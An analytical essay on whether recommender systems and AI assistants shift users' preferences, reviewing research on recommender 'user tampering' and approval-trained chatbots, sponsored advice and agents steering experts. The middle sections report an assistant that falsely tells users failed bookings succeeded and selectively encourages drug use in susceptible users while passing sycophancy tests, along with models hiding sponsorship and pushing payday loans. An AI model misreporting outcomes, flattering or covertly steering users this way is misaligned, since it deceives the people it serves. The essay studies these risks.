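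Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work but doesn't measure how common it is. The penalty would also discourage changes that users might welcome, and a random feed is an odd way to represent life without a recommender. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes separate limits on how far the system may move preferences in a single step and in total. These limits still require a baseline, and according to the paper, a suitable one depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

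In another simulation, the system gave up clicks early to gain more later, as in Hanna's example. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), an algorithm recommended 30 articles in a row to simulated users, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the others. The simulation also assumed a backlash, in which each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

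With left-wing users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. Then, with the users more polarized, it switched to left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users and neither with centrists, whom its choices couldn't polarize. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this strategy user tampering.

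A much cruder rule, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because their algorithm kept settling on tampering even though a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. The similar rewards also mean that tampering gained very little, even in a simulation designed to make it possible.

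*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that trying to make a system myopic can fail to solve the problem, even though a system that ignored later rewards would have no reason to invest in them. In the paper's terms, an incentive is hidden when it exists but the system learns to act as if it did not. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A truly myopic agent should always defect, and agents trained with an ordinary learning method generally did.

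The researchers then trained groups of these agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many now learned to cooperate, although each agent's own training still counted only the current round. Agents that happened to cooperate tended to start the next round in a better position, so they were less likely to be replaced.

The same selection had a similar effect in a toy news service designed so that every article shown increased the user's interest in its topic. Predictions became more accurate, and users' interests changed more. Success here meant accurate prediction, so predictable users were an advantage in themselves, as in Russell's wording. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the agents among environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier moves. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

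### An incentive, a side effect or a decision

A feed could change its users because its training rewards the change, as Russell argues. It could also change them as a side effect. Suppose Hanna had clicked on races with probability 0.55 from the start. A myopic system would then show her races on the first evening because 0.55 is more than 0.5, and her taste would change as before, without the system giving up early clicks or considering future ones. Finally, the operator could promote certain content to change what users think or want.

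These routes need different remedies. Shortening the system's horizon weakens its incentive to change users but doesn't stop it from changing them as a side effect. Both problems would remain even if the company had a well-meaning owner.

### What companies actually run

Documented practice best fits the view that changing the user is a side effect. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) says that most deployed systems, including those of Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou, combine predicted responses using a hand-designed formula such as a weighted sum. A system that ranks this way cannot trade ten unpopular races for ninety popular ones.

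Such a formula can still amplify a type of content that nobody chose to promote. Li and Gao compared posts on X that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sources, compared with 46.4% for reliable ones. In a weighted sum, enough likes can make up for missing replies, so a post can rise on quick reactions alone. In Li and Gao's simulation, changing the weights did little to narrow the resulting gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. The gap narrowed considerably when the system held a post back until it predicted enough replies and quotes.

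A myopic system may also just misread people. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed treated outrage as interest, and moved further from what users cared about as it got better at reading their behaviour. The feed doesn't seem to have made users want what it showed them.

Later rewards can still enter a myopic formula indirectly. One of the 15 responses on X's list is the viewer following the post's author. A follow happens immediately but keeps affecting what the viewer sees, as in the X experiment. If X gives follows a positive weight, its system favours posts with lasting consequences without estimating those consequences.

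Companies also tune their formulas. Wu and colleagues say that they use automated searches to find better weights. When a company tries several versions of a feed on different users for weeks and keeps the most successful, it selects among them much as Krueger and colleagues did among agents in their experiments. A version could win partly because its users had changed. The selection pressure is probably weaker than in the experiments, because they copied everything the successful agents had learned, while a search over weights adjusts a small set of numbers.

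Some companies have put long-horizon methods into production. YouTube replaced its hand-designed formula with the system that Wu and colleagues describe, first on the page where people watch videos and later on its home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. For each candidate video, the system estimates how much more satisfaction will follow if the user clicks on it than if they leave the list without clicking. If people who click on their first race video go on to enjoy many more over the next few days, the first video gets some of the credit. The estimate is the same whether those viewers discovered an interest they already had or acquired a new one.

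YouTube's design limits this incentive in two ways. The main reward measures people's satisfaction with what they watch rather than counting clicks. The system also trains on users' activity from the past few days, so it can't credit a video for changing someone's taste if that change takes months to increase the reward. The gains were modest, with the first version increasing YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% and a better model of how people click adding 0.66%.

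Other companies report similar methods. At Meta, Zhu and Nikulkov tested one on a recommender that handles billions of impressions a day, and it beat the existing system on long-term engagement. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou that estimates the long-run value of pairing a viewer with a creator. It increased average watch time by 0.131% and the share of users who returned each week by 0.021%, and the engineers consider even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant at that scale. A company that keeps improvements this small would also keep one that came from changing people's tastes, and it couldn't tell the difference from its engagement figures.

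A system that uses reinforcement learning does not necessarily optimize far ahead. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes using reinforcement learning to align recommendations with users' preferences, which need not involve any reward from later visits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies generally use the method only in a narrow part of an existing system. Some deployed recommenders have the incentive that Russell describes, but in the best-documented case it covers days rather than years.

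*RecoMind* (2025) comes closest to testing Hanna's example on real people. In a test on 40 million users, engineers at a video platform compared a system that maximized value over a whole session with one that chose each item for its immediate reward. The session-level system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%. But the published results cover only users' responses, so they can't show whether the system changed users' tastes or served their existing tastes better.

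An operator's decisions are harder to study. Li and Gao distinguish the predictions from the weights that multiply them, which they call "a judgment made by the platform". When X cut the weight of a reply, it changed what the system favoured without the algorithm having to learn anything. An operator can make such a decision without aiming to change anyone's preferences, and an outsider can rarely establish the motive from code. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where X's 2025 code relied on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the code lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, multiplying them by 0.75 by default, but X can override that number privately. These gaps are not evidence that anyone at X tried to change users' views, but they mean the released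 code can't rule it out.

### What the field evidence can separate

The field experiments measured the effect of a feed, and any of the three routes could have produced the shift on X. The high like counts of the promoted posts don't show which one did. A myopic system favours popular posts, but a long-horizon system might too, after it has given up some early engagement and changed what users engage with.

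The experiments show that a feed can affect people without any incentive to change them. When researchers reranked hostile posts on X, their browser extension followed a fixed rule and received no reward for users' reactions, yet users' feelings towards the other party changed. A company's feed could therefore still change users even if the company removed every reward for doing so.

Researchers would need the companies' internal records to distinguish the routes. An operator's decision should appear as a change in settings that affects many users at once. To detect the incentive, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing whether the system recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In practice, researchers could look for cases where the system shows people a run of items with low predicted response and their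 responses then rise. This pattern isn't conclusive, because recommenders also show unpromising items to learn about users. YouTube's system, for example, occasionally moves a random video to the top.

A better test would randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-horizon system with the same items and the same measure of reward. After some months, researchers would give all users the same feed and ask them what they wanted to see and what mattered to them. Companies already randomly assign users to different ranking systems when they test new ones, so they would mainly need to run the trial for longer and add the questions at the end.

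## Whether goals stated by the user remove that incentive

Apart from one query about a brake, Hanna never told her video app what she wanted, so it relied on her clicks. With an assistant, she states her goal. If she asks for a spreadsheet comparing the cost of living in the two cities, its totals for rent, travel and tax are either right or wrong. When a figure is wrong, she can explain the mistake in a sentence, which is far more than a "not interested" button allows. The assistant would gain nothing by changing her tastes for this task, because she needs the same calculation however much she cares about her career.

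If all assistance worked like this, assistants' objectives would give them no incentive to change their users. The last step of the inference from recommender systems would then fail, at least where it relies on the objective.

### Who decides what in a coding session

Programming comes closest to this picture. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

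People mostly set the goals and left Claude to decide how to reach them, much as Drexler hoped. The 30% of planning decisions that Claude made still matter, because deciding what counts as done is close to deciding what the goal is. The figures also can't show whether people would have set the same goals without Claude's earlier suggestions.

Programming is also unusually easy to check. Being able to correct an assistant in words helps most when users know enough to notice its mistakes. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if the classifier labeled the person's aim as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. By this standard, people classified as novices at the task succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or better. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the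 time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Even here, Anthropic didn't observe whether anyone later used the code. Hanna has no tests to run on her decision about the hospital job, and like most people, she has had little practice moving to another city.

### The prompt, the reward and the income

The goal a user states is only one of the objectives that shape an assistant's advice. Developers also train the model to earn a reward, and the company that provides it needs revenue. These objectives can all favour the same advice, but nothing guarantees that they will.

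In the reward-based part of training, developers adjust the model to raise the average score of its replies:

E[R(x, y)]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the model's reply and R is the score. Hanna's goal is part of x, which the model uses as information, but training maximises R. If R records whether a program passes its tests, scoring well is nearly the same as satisfying the request. If R records whether the user clicked a thumbs-up, the score depends on the user's judgement as well as on the reply. As with an engagement metric, a model can then score higher by giving better advice or by making people easier to please.

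The provider's income affects the advice less directly, by influencing which versions of a model the company keeps, what standing instructions it places ahead of the user's message, and what appears beside the reply. Hanna might ask for help deciding about the job on a free plan where a removal firm pays to advertise, using a model that its developer trained partly on what earlier users liked. She can see only her own goal, not the goals behind the training and the advertising.

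### When the reward is the user's approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when an assistant is rewarded for users' approval. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on this feedback, had it talk to simulated users again, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

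In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This second tactic replaces the user's goal with one that the assistant can meet.

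In another setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use, and some rewarded replies that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users to give in to the temptation and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows how this selectivity can increase approval. Suppose candid advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of all users, while encouragement gets one from 90% of the susceptible 2% and from 30% of the rest. Per 100 users, candid advice for everyone gets 60 thumbs-up, and encouragement for everyone gets about 31. Encouraging only the two susceptible users and giving the rest candid advice gets 60.6. That is slightly more than candid advice for everyone, and a developer looking at average behaviour would hardly notice the difference.

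Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy missed this targeting. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same on these tests as it had before training.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false confirmations in the booking setting, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

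None of this required a long-horizon objective, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, and they concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The experiments show what training on approval can produce, but they don't measure how often that happens.

A milder version soon appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some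 expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

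Suppose Hanna has argued with her sister about the move and asks an assistant how to make peace. A reply that takes her side could leave her less interested in making peace, and she might well give it a thumbs-up. A developer who trains on that rating then rewards the model for weakening her stated goal. The experiments don't establish that people's goals changed, rather than their beliefs about who was at fault. But they do show that people can give higher ratings to advice that serves their stated goal less well.

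Newer models have replaced many of those that Cheng and colleagues tested, so the 50% figure doesn't describe today's assistants. A good score on a current sycophancy test would be only limited reassurance, because a model that targeted a few people easily passed earlier tests.

### Advertisers arrive

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026), the company selects ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. It labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and doesn't show them for sensitive topics such as health or politics. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't read conversations.

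ChatGPT's advertising business has grown fast. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. By December, ads had reached about 90 countries, but only on the Free and Go plans, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, a Taiwanese news report. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion less than a month before Cyber Monday and an annual rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday itself. Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's total annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

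Stating a goal may not protect the user, because stated goals are part of what OpenAI sells to advertisers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a place "where decisions take shape" and says that people arrive with clear goals, such as looking for a job. An assistant can read in Hanna's first message that she might move house, which a video app would have to guess from her clicks.

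Google is moving towards placing ads within its advice. It already shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine, and in October 2026 it announced that it would expand them beyond the United States. Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%* adds that Google plans sponsored recommendations in AI-generated answers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google is also bringing agents to its search engine and intends to make money from them later.

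Among the large providers, Anthropic has made the clearest promise to avoid advertising. In February it said that Claude would remain free of ads and sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its responses, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*. Google has made a weaker commitment for its separate Gemini app. BestMediaInfo's *ChatGPT to test ads in the US* quotes a Google executive who said in January that the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that". Such plans can change, as they did at OpenAI, which adopted advertising after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had opposed it.

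### What models do when a company has a favourite

OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of the answers matters because many models will promote a sponsor if the company deploying them suggests it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The booking company's standing instructions encouraged them to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored ticket or a comparable one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored ticket more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

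Even when users asked to book with a particular airline, GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on brought up the sponsored alternative more than 90% of the time. Across the models, an average of 65% of replies that mentioned the alternative did not disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a user who checked every claim would have found nothing wrong.

Instructing the models to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations in many of them, but often not to zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often with this instruction than without it, sometimes in over 90% of trials.

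The models appear to have followed a hint from the company rather than worked out how to maximise its revenue, because their recommendations responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the size of the commission. An assistant that a company trained on sales would be more like a commercial recommender, but these trials don't show how such an assistant would behave. They also don't show that ChatGPT's ads affect its answers, because the researchers put the sponsorship into the instructions themselves.

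One finding strongly supports the idea that users can correct an assistant in words. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment on ten models with publicly released weights and two older OpenAI models. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open models and from 53% to zero on the other two.

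But users have to suspect a problem before they ask for a comparison table, and most replies don't disclose the sponsor. A comparison also helps less when every product in the category is a bad idea. In another test, a user described money troubles to an assistant whose sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 95.8% of theirs.

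### Goals that leave the important part open

An assistant can depart from a user's wishes even without a sponsor. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to the profiles and email inboxes of 32 invented people, half wealthy and half in financial trouble. Every user made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco, ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models, covering flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes.

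They measured the average price of what an agent recommended to wealthy users, minus the average for poorer users:

Δ = E[price | wealthy] − E[price | in financial trouble]

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier people in every domain with reliable data, although nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. When the researchers blocked access to financial information, the gap for flights largely disappeared, so wealth was influencing the recommendations.

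Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that this could be good service, since someone with more money may prefer a better seat. But the user hadn't said so. A user who mentions only a meeting in Chicago has specified the destination but left the agent to decide how much to spend on comfort, and the agents based that decision on what they found in the inbox.

More precise instructions narrowed the gap between the prices recommended to wealthy and poorer users, but the wording mattered. When users asked for the cheapest option, the gap for flights was only about $20 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The researchers suspect that models may interpret "cheapest" relative to what they think the user can comfortably afford. A price limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable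 models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A stated goal therefore constrains an assistant best when it contains a number. Hanna can put a number on her rent, but not on being around while her sister's children grow up. If she asks whether she should take the job, the assistant has to weigh her salary and career against weekends with the children, or ask her to do it. If it can read her email, it will find many messages from the hospital and her bank but almost nothing about the weekends, which she arranges by phone. Advice based on her email could give too much weight to money, even if nobody intended that.

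That would be a steered choice rather than a preference shift. The users in these trials were invented, so the trials can't show whether real people come to share the priorities an assistant fills in for them. The results do show that a request can leave part of the user's goal unstated, and that current models often supply the missing part without telling the user. In the flight trials, agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper option existed or that they had taken the user's wealth into account.

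Assistants are also useful largely because they infer preferences that users don't state, and few people would want to list every preference before booking a flight. But when a user is choosing between a salary and a family, asking is a small inconvenience compared with the harm a wrong guess could do.

### Whether the market can correct the rest

Defenders of assistants can point out that people pay for tools that get things done, cancel the ones that don't, and can choose among several competitors. Video sites, by contrast, earned their money from users' attention, whether or not those users thought their time was well spent.

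When users can see the results of a task, developers probably do have an incentive to make their assistants succeed at it. A customer whose program crashes knows it at once. Over the seven months that Anthropic studied, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A change in what people used the tool for could explain part of the decline, but we would expect a decline if developers were working to make their models succeed.

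This discipline weakens when the user can't see the result, as with the failed bookings. It may also weaken when the result takes years. If Hanna moves, she will judge the decision with the preferences she has by then, without having seen the life she would have had at home. If the advice has led her to care more about her career, she may count the move as a success for that reason.

Subscriptions give a provider some reason not to maximise the time people spend. A subscriber on a flat fee who chats all day costs the company more in computing than one who gets an answer and leaves. But most people don't subscribe. About 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Providers also need subscribers to renew, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the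 model that flattered them.

OpenAI currently has strong reasons to seek more income from everyone else. Its annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, and it plans to roll out ads more widely, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an internal memo obtained by Bloomberg that revenue would replace user numbers as the company's core measure. This target affects which products the company builds, and income counts equally toward it whether or not earning it changes the user's goals. However, a company target is not a training reward, and more revenue could come from better products.

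Competition has had some effect. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial promoting its product as ad-free. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days of users publicly complaining about its flattery. In both cases, people could see what they objected to.

The gap in recommended prices is much harder to see, because each user sees only their own results. A model from Anthropic had the largest gap even though the company had renounced advertising, so removing that source of income isn't enough to keep an assistant to the user's stated goal. Competition can make assistants less helpful where people prefer the less helpful answer. If Hanna asks two assistants about the argument with her sister, she may keep using the one that takes her side even if its advice is worse.

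## Choosing from a ranked list and choosing among plans the system wrote

An assistant can pursue Hanna's stated goal, earn no reward for changing it, and still decide which plans she reads. Recommenders' control over which options people see may likewise have changed users even where the engagement objective did not. An assistant has more control than a recommender because it writes the options and can also choose the criteria for comparing them.

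### Four plans for one decision

Suppose there are four possible plans for Hanna's decision about the hospital job, each with one score out of ten for her career and another for her family life.

| Plan | Career | Family | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accept and move | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B: accept, move and come home one weekend a month | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| C: accept for a trial period and keep her flat | 5 | 7 | 6 |
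| D: decline and ask her current employer for a raise | 3 | 9 | 6 |

If Hanna weighs career and family equally, she prefers C or D. If the assistant shows her only A and B and she picks one, she gets a career plan. Nobody forced her and her goal hasn't changed, but the plan doesn't fit that goal as well as C or D would. She could reject both plans and ask for more, but only if it occurs to her that better ones exist.

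Her choice also says less about her than it seems to. Let w be the weight she gives her career, between 0 and 1, so that each plan is worth

w × career + (1 − w) × family

Plan A is the best of the four only if w is above 5/9, or about 0.56, so someone who picks A from the full list must care somewhat more about career than about family. Picking A over B shows only that w is at least 0.5. An assistant that took Hanna's choice as a sign of ambition would misread her, and its next set of plans could lean further towards her career.

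Living with the plan might then change what Hanna values. Suppose she moves, and a year at the hospital raises w from 0.5 to 0.6. Plan A is now worth 6.2 to her, B 6.0, C 5.8 and D 5.4. If she were offered all four plans again, she would choose A, and she could honestly report that the assistant had given her what she wanted. This would be a preference shift, even though the assistant only left two plans off a list. The move could instead lower w, if missing the children made her value them more.

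An assistant can get the same result without leaving anything out. It could list all four plans but warn that a trial period would leave her exhausted at weekends and that staying in a job she resents would spoil her time with her family. If the warnings lead Hanna to take two points off the family scores of C and D, each averages 5, and A and B score higher.

### Ratings that moved ratings

Researchers studied how a recommender's presentation affects people long before chatbots could make arguments. Many systems show users a prediction of how much they will like an item, such as a number of stars. In experiments going back to 2003, researchers artificially raised or lowered that number. The ratings people gave after consuming the item shifted in the same direction.

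*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and calls the effect preference pollution, because designers assume that a rating given afterwards reflects only the person's experience of the item. Psychologists would call this anchoring, in which a number people see first pulls their later estimates towards it.

The company then treats the distorted rating as fact. Suppose Hanna's app predicts that she will give a race video four stars. She would have given it three, but with the prediction in mind she gives it three and a half. The system's error appears to be half a star instead of a whole one, and the system learns from a rating it helped produce. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a related problem. People mostly respond to what a system shows them, so its data contain little about what it left out. If Hanna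 never saw plan C, the system can't learn from her history that she would have preferred it.

Changing someone's rating is still very different from changing their ends. Hanna may have enjoyed the video just as much as she would have without seeing the prediction, and used the prediction only to interpret the rating scale. The experiments are better evidence that a system can distort what people report about their preferences than that it can change those preferences.

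### The same books, promoted by position and by argument

Two linked experiments from early 2026 compared a ranked list with a chatbot, and a neutral chatbot with a persuasive one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. They randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

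One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. A second group told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them a row of neutrally described books with the sponsored ones first. For a third group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A follow-up experiment repeated the persuasion in two versions. In one, participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In the other, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

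Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection figures below are the share of those guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
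| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position had little effect. The result for search was not significantly different from the 20% expected by chance, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot was not significant either. The instruction to persuade added another 34 percentage points. The effect was similar across five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

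Position probably matters more in a feed, where people take in one item after another, than when they choose a single book to keep. The experiment also never removed the alternatives, since the chatbot's searches returned four unsponsored books for every sponsored one. Its results therefore concern order and argument, not the kind of omission that left Hanna with only A and B.

In the transcripts, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They praised almost every sponsored book and attached caveats and warnings to the others far more often. They rarely made outright false claims. Conversations were most likely to end with a sponsored choice when the model had criticized the alternatives or described them without enthusiasm. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each person, but the criticism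 resembles the warnings that lowered the scores of plans C and D.

People who saw the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups with and without labels also took part about three weeks apart, which makes this comparison less reliable than the others. More than half of the people who had received a warning and could see the labels still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that a label shows people that the product is promoted but doesn't help them recognise the chatbot's arguments as part of the promotion.

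To find out whether people valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered them a dollar in place of it. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and made the offer again. The share who kept their book barely changed in the search group but fell by 3.2 percentage points with the neutral chatbot and by about 5 in each persuasion group, where roughly a quarter to a third of people still kept the book.

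The evidence is thin for Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the models created genuine conviction. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have wanted the book much. The chatbot may only have replaced one mildly appealing novel with another. People who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. The chatbots steered people's choices, but nothing in the results suggests that anyone's taste in books changed.

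### An agent with a favourite method

Unlike choosing between novels, planning usually involves a series of decisions about how to compare the options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from a common assumption about such work, that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The experiment behind it tested that assumption on 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the experiment in full.

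Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. On the way they faced four choices of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs;
- compare the farms' levels of productivity after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much productivity changed over time;
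- assess all members of the cooperative, or only the farms enrolled in the programme;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to those that produce more.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to make an honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

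Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lowest on which farms to include (81%) and highest on how to measure productivity (92%), according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. Let s be the share of decisions in which the analyst would have followed the agent whichever option it favoured. In the remaining decisions, the analyst's own judgement would match the coin about half the time. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, then

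s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86

which gives s = 0.72. In nearly three quarters of the decisions, in other words, the coin settled the method. The direct estimate in the paper is also 72 percentage points.

According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other side, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

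When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The analysts may have adopted arguments they found convincing and forgotten where they came from, as people often do. Turner sensibly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

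The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The main analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, estimates the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the unadjusted analysis gave a significant p-value of 0.037, and that both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass. With 50 participants, chance could plausibly explain the difference.

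By that stage, the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a target to compare it with, a productivity gain of 3% to 4%, so the agent had less room to sway them directly. However, their estimates depended on the methods they had chosen earlier, and those choices had largely followed the preferences assigned to the agent by coin flip. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance, those preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

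This matters for any arrangement, such as Drexler's, in which people keep control by choosing among finished proposals. The analysts made the final choice, but much of the outcome already depended on what they had agreed to measure. If Hanna accepts her assistant's suggestion to compare plans by salary, promotion prospects and rent, she may pick the top plan independently and still end up far from her family.

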